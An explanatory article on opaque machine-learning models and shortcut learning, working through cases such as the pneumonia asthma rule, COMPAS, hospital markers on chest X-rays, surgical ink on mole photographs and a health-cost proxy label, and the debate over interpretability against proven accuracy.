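# Opaque Models in Medicine, Criminal Justice and Finance, and Why People Miss Decisions Made for the Wrong Reasons

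## What is an opaque model, and what does it mean to decide for the wrong reasons?

An opaque model, or black box, is a model whose route from input to output people cannot follow, because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Many such models come from machine learning, which fits a mathematical function to past cases to make predictions about new ones. Doctors, judges, police officers, lenders and traders use models to help decide who needs treatment, who stays in jail, who gets a loan and what to buy or sell. A model can make a wrong-reason decision, which is a correct answer that rests on something with no sound bearing on the question. This is a particular hazard with opaque models because nobody can detect it from the answer alone, and the answer may become wrong as soon as circumstances change.

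### The asthma rule

The standard example comes from a mid-1990s research project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit the high-risk patients and treat the low-risk ones at home. Home treatment saves money and is safer for people who do not need a hospital, since hospitals are dangerous for anyone with a weak immune system. Low-risk patients would get antibiotics and advice to call if they did not feel better, according to slides by Rich Caruana, a computer scientist who worked on the project (Caruana, 2017).

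*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997) compared eight methods. The researchers used each one to fit a model to the records of 9,847 patients, then tested it on 4,352 others set aside from the same source, which is called a held-out test. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most accurate models were neural networks, which pass the inputs through layers of weighted sums. On one dataset the neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The 1997 researchers nevertheless refused to use the neural networks on patients and chose logistic regression.

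A rule from one of the less accurate methods put them off. This method produced readable if-then statements, and according to one of them, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Doctors know that asthma raises the risk. The rule matched the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana also notes in his slides that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

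The rule was dangerous even though it was accurate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 in 100 asthmatic patients die when they get intensive care, and that 20 in 100 would die at home. A model that gives asthmatic patients a 5% risk will do very well on a held-out test, because the test patients went to the same hospitals and got the same intensive care. But the model estimates the risk of death with that care, and the doctor needs to know the risk without it. A doctor who reads 5% as "safe to send home" would take away the care that kept the risk at 5% and expose the patient to a risk of 20%.

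Nobody was harmed, since the team stopped before any trial, but some of the evidence is indirect. The team inferred that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern because a weaker method had, and nobody looked inside the networks to check. The inference seems safe, given that logistic regression also attached a lower risk to asthma. The intensive-care explanation also relies on medical knowledge, because the 46 features in the dataset that Caruana and colleagues later reanalysed include no record of treatment. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) calls the explanation only likely, and suggests that a model with treatment among its inputs would probably show asthma raising the risk.

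The team could have fixed the neural networks' error about asthma, for instance by dropping the asthma feature and retraining them, but they worried about similar errors they had not found. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia may also have received aggressive treatment, which could have led the networks to treat pregnancy as lowering risk. Because the networks were opaque, the team had no good way to check.

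### Two kinds of black box, and two ways to see inside

In her widely cited critique *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) uses "black box" for both functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and functions that are proprietary. The pneumonia networks were black boxes because of their complexity. No single number in such a network stands for the effect of asthma. The asthma input feeds many weighted sums, which feed further sums, so its effect on the output depends on the patient's age, breathing, blood tests and other inputs. Modern networks are much more complex. In *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) point out that diagnostic models often contain millions of weighted parameters, far more than anyone can hold in mind. The training is also hard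 to follow, since small changes in the data, or even in the order of the examples, can lead to a different final model.

A model can also be opaque because its owner keeps it secret. An earlier version of Rudin's critique, *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* (2018), discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Experts designed COMPAS from surveys, and its documentation suggests that people could understand the model quite easily if the company published it. Outsiders can see which variables go into a complex but public model and study its parts, but they may be unable even to run a secret one on test cases. Some models are both secret and complex, and Rudin notes that sellers have a motive to make them complex, because a competitor could easily work out a very simple formula from its results.

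An interpretable model is a model simple enough in form that people can read how it reaches each output. What counts as simple depends on the field and the reader, and Rudin doubts that one definition could serve for all. The model that Caruana and colleagues fitted in 2015 to the records of 9,847 pneumonia patients, the same training set as in the earlier study, is a good specimen. It has this form:

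log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a grid for a pair of features such as age and cancer. The model has 46 curves and 10 grids. It adds the baseline to the patient's value on each curve and grid, then converts the total to a probability. A total of 0 means a 50% risk, and a total of about −2.2 means 10%. Because the terms are added together, anyone can look at the asthma term alone, see that it lowers the predicted risk, and set it to zero.

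The interpretable model had the same flaw as its predecessors, but because it was readable, people could see the wrong reason. It also showed two patterns that the 1990s team had not noticed: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain each seemed to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected that early, aggressive care explained these too, but they left the question for further investigation.

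A post hoc explanation is an account of a black box's output that a separate method produces afterwards. The method typically uses the black box's recorded inputs and outputs to approximate the relation between them. One common type, the saliency map, highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the result. The account may not match how the black box works. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts arrest from age and criminal history and does not use race. Since race correlates with both in the data, an explanation method could reproduce most of the predictions with the rule that the person will be arrested because they are black, which would misdescribe the model. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models, while Hatherley and colleagues hold that approximate explanations can still help doctors.

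### Right answers, wrong reasons

A model has no motives, so "reasons" here means the features and relations its output depends on. Whether a reason is sound depends on the question. Past intensive care is closely related to which patients in the records survived, but it is not a sound basis for deciding who can safely go home. The table uses imagined pneumonia patients to show right and wrong answers reached for sound and unsound reasons.

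| | Sound reason | Wrong reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | The model rates a young patient with normal breathing as low risk because of age and breathing. The patient recovers at home. | The model rates an asthmatic patient as low risk because past asthmatic patients got intensive care. This patient gets it too, and recovers. |
| Wrong answer | The model rates a similar young patient as low risk on the same grounds. The patient dies of a rare complication. | The model rates an asthmatic patient as low risk because past asthmatic patients got intensive care. The doctor sends this patient home, and the patient dies. |

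The model's error on the young patient who died is one that any accurate risk estimate allows for, because 2 in 100 patients with a 2% risk die. The two asthmatic patients matter more. The model gave both the same output for the same reasons, and only the care they received made one prediction look right and the other wrong.

Ordinary testing cannot show whether a model reached a correct answer for a sound reason or a wrong one. It only compares the model's outputs with what happened, so two models that give identical outputs for every test patient get identical scores, whatever those outputs depend on. Even if a tester suspected a problem with asthma and scored the model on asthmatic patients alone, it would pass, because asthmatic patients in the records really did die less often. It would also pass at a second hospital if that hospital, too, sent asthmatic patients to intensive care. Sending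 some asthmatic patients home and counting the deaths would expose the error, but it would be unethical.

Even the "correct answers" used to judge a model can be uncertain. Death is easy to record, but many medical models are trained on expert opinion. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses multiple myeloma, a cancer that doctors diagnose partly by counting plasma cells in bone marrow. The diagnosis requires at least 10%, and trained specialists disagree about which borderline cells to count. When researchers settle these disagreements by majority vote, the final label doesn't show that the specialists disagreed. A test accuracy of 94% then means that the model matches the labels 94% of the time, not necessarily that it is right about 94% of patients.

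### What people need reasons for

The pneumonia team needed to know the model's reasons to find its errors, and the lung disease and chest pain patterns suggest how much a careful team can miss without those reasons. Reasons also matter when someone has to judge an unusual case. COMPAS, for example, does not consider how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to account for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know this. A judge who does not know what a score already includes cannot tell whether to adjust it for a fact in the file, and may count the fact twice or leave it out. Similarly, doctors who disagree with a model cannot tell whether it has detected something they missed or made a mistake.

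*Accountable Artificial Intelligence* treats the ability to explain the reasons for a decision, beyond just releasing information, as the key to challenging it. Often the thing to challenge is a simple mistake. COMPAS uses more than 130 items, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, independently of one another, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A defendant who cannot see how the items lead to the score has little chance of showing that a typing error raised it.

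Assigning responsibility is even harder. When a doctor follows a model and the patient is harmed, the doctor may be at fault for not looking closely enough, the developer for building an overconfident model, or the hospital for introducing it without safeguards. Gitau considers this question unresolved in both law and philosophy. Without some idea of why the model gave its answer, it is hard even to tell which of the three made the mistake.

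### Is proven accuracy enough?

A rival view in medical ethics holds that the demand for reasons asks too much, and that medicine has never met it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century though its mechanism is still uncertain. They can rely on these drugs because trials showed that they work. Plausible reasons have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less extensive operations, on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials refuted the theory. If a black box detects disease better than the alternatives, choosing a simpler and less accurate model leaves some patients undiagnosed for the sake of an explanation.

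*Lost in translation*, a paper on prediction in cognitive neurology, takes the same side. It argues that if a black box is the best guide to the right treatment, doctors would find it hard to justify ignoring it only because nobody can explain in words how it works. Human judgement is opaque too, and when an expert gives a reason for a decision, that doesn't show what caused it.

Holders of this view think the pneumonia model correctly predicted who dies under standard care, and that a hospital might even have used it to find patients for whom standard care falls short. In their view, the mistake would have been using it to decide who goes home, because nobody had tested it for that. They propose testing each model on the exact decision it will support, in trials that measure what happens to patients, and forbidding other uses.

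That is a fair diagnosis, but it requires more than accuracy on a test set. People trust a drug because of trials in which patients take it. Nobody acts on a model's output in a held-out test, so the comparison with aspirin covers only models that have been through a trial of their actual use. Such a trial of the pneumonia networks might have revealed the flaw through the deaths of asthmatic patients, whereas reading one rule revealed it without harming anyone. The case for reading a model depends largely on how often people could foresee its flaws just by thinking about where the data came from. Any chest physician might have predicted the asthma problem. But the 1990s team had medical experts and still did not spot the other two suspect patterns, which counts in favour of reading the model, although nobody has confirmed that those patterns were errors. The argument from accuracy is also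 weaker for the defendant with the mistyped form, because a good average does not show whether one person's score is sound.

Both sides have so far treated the model as if it acted alone. In hospitals and courts, a person usually receives the output and makes the final decision. The person and the model form a human-plus-model system, which is judged by that decision. The person may override the model by departing from its output. Experiments are needed to find out whether people do so at the right moments, because they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Gitau considers the danger greatest when the work is hard, time is short and the system seems authoritative. A doctor who knows about asthma would probably have overruled the pneumonia model on asthma, but would have been much more likely to accept a low score for a patient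 with a history of chest pain.

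## How does a model come to be right for the wrong reasons?

A learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts a model's settings to bring the model's outputs closer to the recorded answers, called labels. Any pattern that predicts the labels can help do this. The algorithm has no information about why a pattern holds, so it treats a symptom of disease and a quirk of one hospital's filing system the same if they predict the diagnosis equally well.

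A model can be right for the wrong reasons when it learns a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved, because it had sorted the pictures by position. Sorting by shape would also have passed the test on the original arrangement, and so would counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller.

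### Five ways the records can mislead

Sometimes a cue happens to appear with the label. Most photographs of cows show grass, for example, and Geirhos and colleagues describe image models that fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

Past treatment can also hide a risk, as intensive care did for the asthmatic patients with pneumonia.

Developers may train a model to predict a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters, such as arrest in place of crime. A model could predict arrests perfectly and still mislead people about crime, because arrests also depend on where police patrol and whom they stop. Geirhos and colleagues mention a hiring tool that Amazon trained on past human decisions about applicants. The tool came to favor male applicants, and deleting applicants' names would not have helped, because it could infer gender from details such as the name of an all-women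 college.

Outcomes can be missing for people who were refused or detained, a problem known as selective labels. A judge must grant bail for the court to find out whether a defendant will turn up for trial, and a lender must make a loan to find out whether the applicant will repay. Suppose that 100 defendants have identical files. The judge, who also sees them in person, releases the 60 who seem most reliable, and 6 of them (10%) miss their trial. Of the 40 kept in jail, 16 would have missed theirs if released. The true risk for that file is 22%, but a model trained on the recorded outcomes will estimate it at 10%. Testing on held-out data won't reveal the error, because those data also include only people the judge released.

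The error in this example arises because the judge saw information that was not in the file. If the judge had picked the 60 at random, about 13 of them would have missed their trial, and the model's estimate would have been close to the truth. If the judge had jailed all 100, there would be no outcomes for that kind of file, and the model would have to extrapolate from other defendants.

Finally, a model can rely on information that won't be available when it is used. A model that predicts pneumonia from patients' files will seem very accurate if the files include antibiotics that doctors prescribed after diagnosing pneumonia. It will be much less useful to a doctor who has not yet made the diagnosis.

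### Why the worse model wins the test

Suppose that half the patients at a hospital have a certain disease. A mark, perhaps a tag that one ward adds, appears on 95% of the X-rays of ill patients and 5% of those of healthy ones. A true clinical sign appears in 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the mark and the sign are independent.

The best possible classifier for this hospital weights each cue by the logarithm of its odds of being right. The mark gets ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94, and the sign gets ln(0.80/0.20) = ln 4 = 1.39. The classifier adds a cue's weight if the cue points to disease and subtracts it otherwise. Because half the patients are ill, the total starts at zero, and the final sum is the log-odds of disease.

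| Mark | Clinical sign | Log-odds of disease | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | +4.3 | 98.7% |
| Present | Absent | +1.6 | 82.6% |
| Absent | Present | −1.6 | 17.4% |
| Absent | Absent | −4.3 | 1.3% |

The total is positive whenever the mark is present and negative whenever it is absent. The best classifier therefore always bases its answer on the mark, and the sign changes only its confidence. Even two independent signs of this quality, both contradicting the mark, would not change the answer, because their combined weight is about 2.8, less than the mark's.

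On a held-out test, the classifier that follows the mark scores 95%, while a model that uses only the clinical sign scores 80%, so a developer comparing the two would choose the classifier. At a hospital where the mark has nothing to do with disease, the classifier scores 50%, the same as tossing a coin, and the other model still scores 80%. The classifier's stated confidence is also wrong there. The mark and the sign conflict for half the patients, and for those patients the classifier gives its answers a probability of about 83% but is right 20% of the time.

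More X-rays from the first hospital would only make the 95% estimate more precise, but training on as many from the second as from the first would help if the model could not tell the hospitals apart. The mark would then agree with the diagnosis in 72.5% of the pooled records, its weight would drop to 0.97, and the best classifier would follow the sign. If the model can tell the hospitals apart, the best classifier follows the mark at the first and the sign at the second, and may fail at a third. Geirhos and colleagues cite a pneumonia model that could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from.

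Real networks can depend on a mark just as heavily. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) pasted a hospital tag onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained models to estimate bone age. They then added the tag to X-rays that a model had put in other age groups, and counted the model as dependent on the tag only if it moved more than 85% of these to the pre-puberty group.

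External validation, which means testing a model on data from a different place, time or population, would expose the mark in the worked example, but only because the second hospital uses it differently. The 2025 paper *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* examined this problem for models that answer questions about a text. Researchers often train such a model on one dataset, SQuAD, and use other datasets for external validation. Most of those other datasets contained the same shortcuts. Models trained on two of them, TriviaQA and SearchQA, lost about five times as much accuracy as the SQuAD model when the shortcuts were unavailable.

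### Equal scores, different models

In the worked example, the mark is the better predictor at the first hospital, so any good enough model trained on those records will follow the mark. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a different problem, which can arise even when the sound rule scores as well as any other. Suppose that the mark and the sign always coincide at the first hospital. Models that follow the mark, the sign or any mixture of the two then give the same outputs there. Training will produce one of these models, and which one may depend on incidental choices such as the random numbers that set the starting weights. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models with equally good held-out scores.

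Models that fit the same data equally well can make very different predictions, as in epidemic forecasting. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this rate, but not β and D separately. For example, the rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2, so the early counts fit both. But in the standard model that D'Amour and colleagues use, infections peak at about 30% of the population in the first case and under 5% in the second.

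To test whether this happens in full-scale systems, the researchers trained many copies of the same model, changing only the random choices made in training. Fifty copies of an image classifier had almost identical accuracy on the ordinary test, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The researchers also trained 100 versions of a language model to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but they varied widely in how much they relied on stereotypes linking gender and occupation. The correlation between a version's gender associations and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

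The medical evidence is thinner. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera not in the training data. The copies' AUC varied more on this camera than on the ordinary test. Two copies gave about equally reliable probabilities on the four familiar cameras but not on the new one. The new camera supplied only 287 images, so this is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is.

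How hard a flaw is to fix depends partly on whether it comes from a real conflict in the data or from underspecification. In the worked example, removing the mark lowers the model's score on the held-out test by 15 points, so the developer appears to have made the model worse. When several models tie on that test, the developer can choose the soundest one without lowering the score, but needs some other test to identify it.

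When two features predict the label equally well, a network may still favour one of them. The star and moon network could have used shape but used position instead. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to the "principle of least effort" in linguistics, by which speakers shorten "airplane" to "plane". Standard training methods lean towards simple functions, and the usual training objective encourages a network to stop learning new predictors once a simple one works. They add that what is simple for a network depends on its design and its data, and may not be what a person would find simple.

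### Do larger pretrained models rely on shortcuts less?

Many current models are pretrained, meaning that developers first train them on a huge general collection of data and then adapt them to a particular task. This could help with ties, because the model may already recognise the right feature. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a network trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs relied on a planted shortcut, while a pretrained copy relied more on the animals themselves. However, the pretraining pictures already included cats and dogs, and a general collection may not include the sign a hospital needs its model to recognise.

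The broadest test of size is *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), which compares 194 public models that match images with text. In one test, the models classify a car as a city or country type in composite pictures where the background and a nearby object may both suggest the wrong answer, such as a pickup truck on a city street beside a traffic light. The paper scores each model on the group of pictures where it did worst. Larger models were usually better at ordinary image recognition, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between size and accuracy, but on the car test the correlation was 0.05.

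Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. The larger model scored 4.2 points lower on the car test on average, but it did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, so size seems to have made no consistent difference. The amount of training data mattered more, with a correlation of 0.41, and so did its quality. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% on the car test, against 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size. They credit the filtering for the whole gap, which is too strong because the averages cover different sets of models, although a smaller matched comparison found a difference in the same direction. None of the models had more than 3.6 billion parameters, and none of the tests used medical images.

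*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) also found that smaller models beat larger ones on a minority of tasks. This may be because larger models are more likely to choose plausible wrong options, but the study did not test for shortcuts directly.

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested leading AI models on 175 medical exam questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the accompanying images. Random guessing would give a score of 20%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 37.7% without the images and 66.3% with them. When the researchers also replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its score without images fell to 20%, which suggests that it had been using familiar combinations of questions and options. Its training data may have included some of the questions, since many are online. GPT-4o, an older model, scored only 3.4% without images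 because it often declined to answer, which is arguably what a doctor would want. Newer models did better on the paper's stress tests, but only modestly.

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similar behavior in open models, which averaged 62.6% on medical image questions with everything provided and 54.0% without the images. Some of the clues were in the wording. In 306 questions the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the rest, and accuracy dropped by 6.6 points when the researchers evened out the options. They then built a set of 1,000 questions with fewer such clues, on which the models scored 5.2% without images. The score was this low partly because the researchers chose questions that were difficult and depended on the image.

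Developers can train away some of this reliance, but the model's overall performance can fall. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 124 image questions with a misleading familiar cue, such as an umbrella on a sunny day when the question is about the weather. All 15 scored below chance. The questions came from GPT-4o's mistakes, so they were bound to be hard, at least for GPT-4o. Size had no consistent effect, as the larger of two Llama models did worse than the smaller, while the larger of two Qwen models did better. The researchers then trained the smaller Qwen model on artificial pictures containing misleading cues, and its accuracy on kinds of cue it had not met before rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. Its overall performance fell by 14%, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that shortcuts had contributed to its ordinary score.

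## What have medical models been found to rely on?

Since the pneumonia project of the 1990s, researchers have found medical models relying on which hospital took an X-ray, treatment the patient had already received, ink from a surgeon's pen and the cost of past care. Most of the imaging cases date from 2018 to 2021 and concern convolutional neural networks, which detect small patterns in an image and combine them into larger ones. Researchers now also study models that handle images and text together, which have their own weaknesses.

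### Recognising the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) describe the pneumonia model that could identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. They trained networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai, and used a third, in Indiana, for external validation. Pneumonia was more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%). Most of Mount Sinai's were portable scans of patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and the software that labelled them from radiologists' reports also applied the pneumonia label more liberally.

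A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. It could do better on the combined set than on either part only by using differences between the two systems. Ranking the test X-rays by hospital system alone, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861. About 91% of the pneumonia X-rays came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from NIH, so a guess based on the hospital system usually ranks a patient with pneumonia above one without.

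A separate network, trained to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. Heat maps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Cropping out the tokens would not have hidden an X-ray's origin, since most regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify it. Training at one hospital would not have removed the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, a network perfectly distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colors. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

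A network that can identify a hospital does not necessarily use that information to diagnose pneumonia. To test whether one does, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the two systems differed.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC at the same two systems | AUC in Indiana |
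|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital gave no clue to whether a patient had pneumonia, the network did equally well at the hospitals it was trained on and in Indiana. As the hospital became more informative, the score at the training hospitals rose, and every network trained on an unbalanced set scored lower in Indiana than the one trained on the balanced set. Only 39 patients in Indiana had pneumonia, so the scores there are imprecise and their confidence intervals overlap.

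Pooling the hospitals' data did not make the network worse in Indiana. The pooled network scored 0.815 there, while networks trained on NIH or Mount Sinai alone scored 0.725 and 0.756. Its score of 0.931 on data from the hospitals it was trained on was inflated, and a hospital that bought it because of that score would have been disappointed.

### COVID-19 and the source of the picture

In 2020 several teams reported that their models could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a model using similar data. The 408 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, while the 112,120 X-rays of patients without it came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis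 perfectly.

The model's AUC was about 0.99 on held-out data. DeGrave and colleagues also trained a model on X-rays from one region of Spain, where they expected fewer shortcuts, and tested each model on the other's data. The AUCs fell to 0.76 and 0.70. Since guessing gives 0.5, one model lost nearly half its advantage over guessing and the other about 60%. Simpler models did no better. The gap also remained when the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on them, so it did not arise merely because some infected patients had clear lungs.

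Further experiments helped to identify the cues. Saliency maps often highlighted the markers for left and right, the edges of the image and the patient's shoulders, as well as the lungs. The researchers then trained another network to redraw X-rays from one group to resemble those from the other. It changed the haziness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but also often added or removed markers and altered the edges of the image.

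Finally, they swapped the markers between X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19. In the pair they show, putting the infected patient's marker on the uninfected patient's X-ray raised the model's estimated probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. Only 4 of 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size raised it more. The opposite swap lowered the infected patient's estimate only from nearly 100% to about 99%, so the marker was not the model's only evidence.

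External validation can miss some of these cues. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray at both familiar and new hospitals. If men are more likely to have COVID-19 at both, a model can gain accuracy from sex at both. This shortcut is hard to see because sex affects the whole image and leaves no tag to crop out or highlight. If a saliency map covers the chest, a radiologist could easily conclude that the model was using the lungs. The researchers conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of disease. That is plausible, but they measured only the half of performance that disappeared at the new hospitals, and inferred that part of the rest also came from shortcuts.

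Better data can remove some cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that differences in sharpness and contrast could separate infected from uninfected patients in COVIDx, an early public collection that computer scientists assembled. The same test found no such differences in three collections that medical professionals had curated. But the test covered only particular shortcuts, and the Spanish data had also seemed safe.

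Few of these models seem to have been fit for use. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a systematic review a year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable imaging models, and shortcut learning was a major reason. Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) note in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, that another review of 232 COVID-19 prediction models of all kinds rated almost all of them at high or unclear risk of bias.

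### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. A model can therefore identify many cases by detecting the drain, but doctors have already diagnosed those patients.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a copy of a well-known network trained on the NIH X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain, then recorded which patients in the test set had one. The network's AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Its overall AUC looked good, at 0.87, because 80% of the collapsed lungs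 in the test set had a drain. The network did worse on the untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because a collapsed lung can kill if nobody treats it.

Those scores alone do not prove that the network was detecting drains, because the treated cases might have been easier to see for other reasons. Later work makes the drain explanation more convincing. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that models gave higher probabilities of a collapsed lung when a drain was present, whether or not the patient had a collapsed lung. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance fell on both the NIH data and CheXpert, another public collection, when researchers excluded images with drains.

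Testing at another hospital might not reveal this shortcut, because doctors everywhere put drains in patients with collapsed lungs. Zech and colleagues had warned that a model relying on common medical practice could generalise well and still be of little clinical use. In an emergency department, for instance, it might miss a collapsed lung because no doctor had yet inserted a drain. The asthma rule had the same weakness, because it also reflected common medical practice.

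Averages can hide failures even when a model doesn't rely on a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also studied a network that detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, where a doctor would most want help. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, so they barely affected the average.

Finding such groups usually takes a specialist's time, so the researchers tried to automate part of the work with a simple algorithm that sorted the test images into clusters. For collapsed lungs, this produced one cluster with many errors, in which 17% of patients had drains, and one with few errors, in which 84% did. A person would still have to notice the drains. On a set of bone X-rays, the method did not separate the groups that mattered.

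### Ink around a mole

The ink case matters because the product was already approved as a medical device in Europe. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a network that estimates the probability that a mole is melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Surgeons mark the skin with a violet pen, and the researchers photographed the same 130 moles with and without ink. They then cropped the photographs to remove the markings. The patient numbers in the table were calculated from the study's percentages.

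| Photographs | Melanomas detected (of 23) | Harmless moles flagged (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped to remove ink | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

This is stronger evidence than a comparison between hospitals, because the moles were identical and only the ink changed. The ink more than tripled the false alarms. The AUC fell much less and so understated the problem, because it measures only whether melanomas rank above harmless moles. Ink raised the scores of both, so many harmless moles crossed the warning threshold while still ranking below the melanomas.

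The researchers suggest that melanomas in the training photographs may have had markings more often than harmless moles did, which is plausible because doctors would tend to mark the moles that worry them. The network also did better on the cropped photographs than on the ones that never had ink. This suggests that something else in the surrounding skin was misleading the network, or that it works better when the mole fills the picture. The test included only 23 melanomas and one product as it was in 2018, so it does not show how other devices respond to ink, or how that one does now.

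### Predicting cost instead of need

Unlike the imaging models, which relied on the wrong evidence, an algorithm that American health systems used to decide who should get extra help with managing their care was trained to predict the wrong outcome. According to Abdelqader and colleagues, its developers wanted to identify patients with the greatest future health needs but used future healthcare costs as a proxy label when training it. Black patients had historically cost less than equally ill patients of other races, largely because they had less access to care, so the algorithm systematically failed to identify Black patients with high needs.

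Suppose, using invented numbers, that each point on a scale of illness adds $1,000 a year to the cost of a White patient's care and $700 to that of a Black patient. If the program accepts everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, White patients qualify above 8 points, but Black patients qualify only above about 11.4. Even if every prediction is accurate, the program refuses a Black patient with 10 points of illness and accepts a White patient with 9.

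A held-out test would not find the error, because it would compare the predictions with the costs of other patients from the same system. External validation would not find it at any health system with the same inequality. Even an interpretable model could look sensible, since it would show costs rising with age and illness. To find the error, someone would have to check what the model was predicting and then compare how ill Black and White patients with the same score were. Removing race from the inputs might not help, just as removing names would not have fixed Amazon's hiring tool.

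The developers could choose a better label than cost, such as a measure of illness. But records of illness depend partly on whether a doctor has diagnosed the patient, so they may understate the needs of people with poor access to care, though probably less than cost does.

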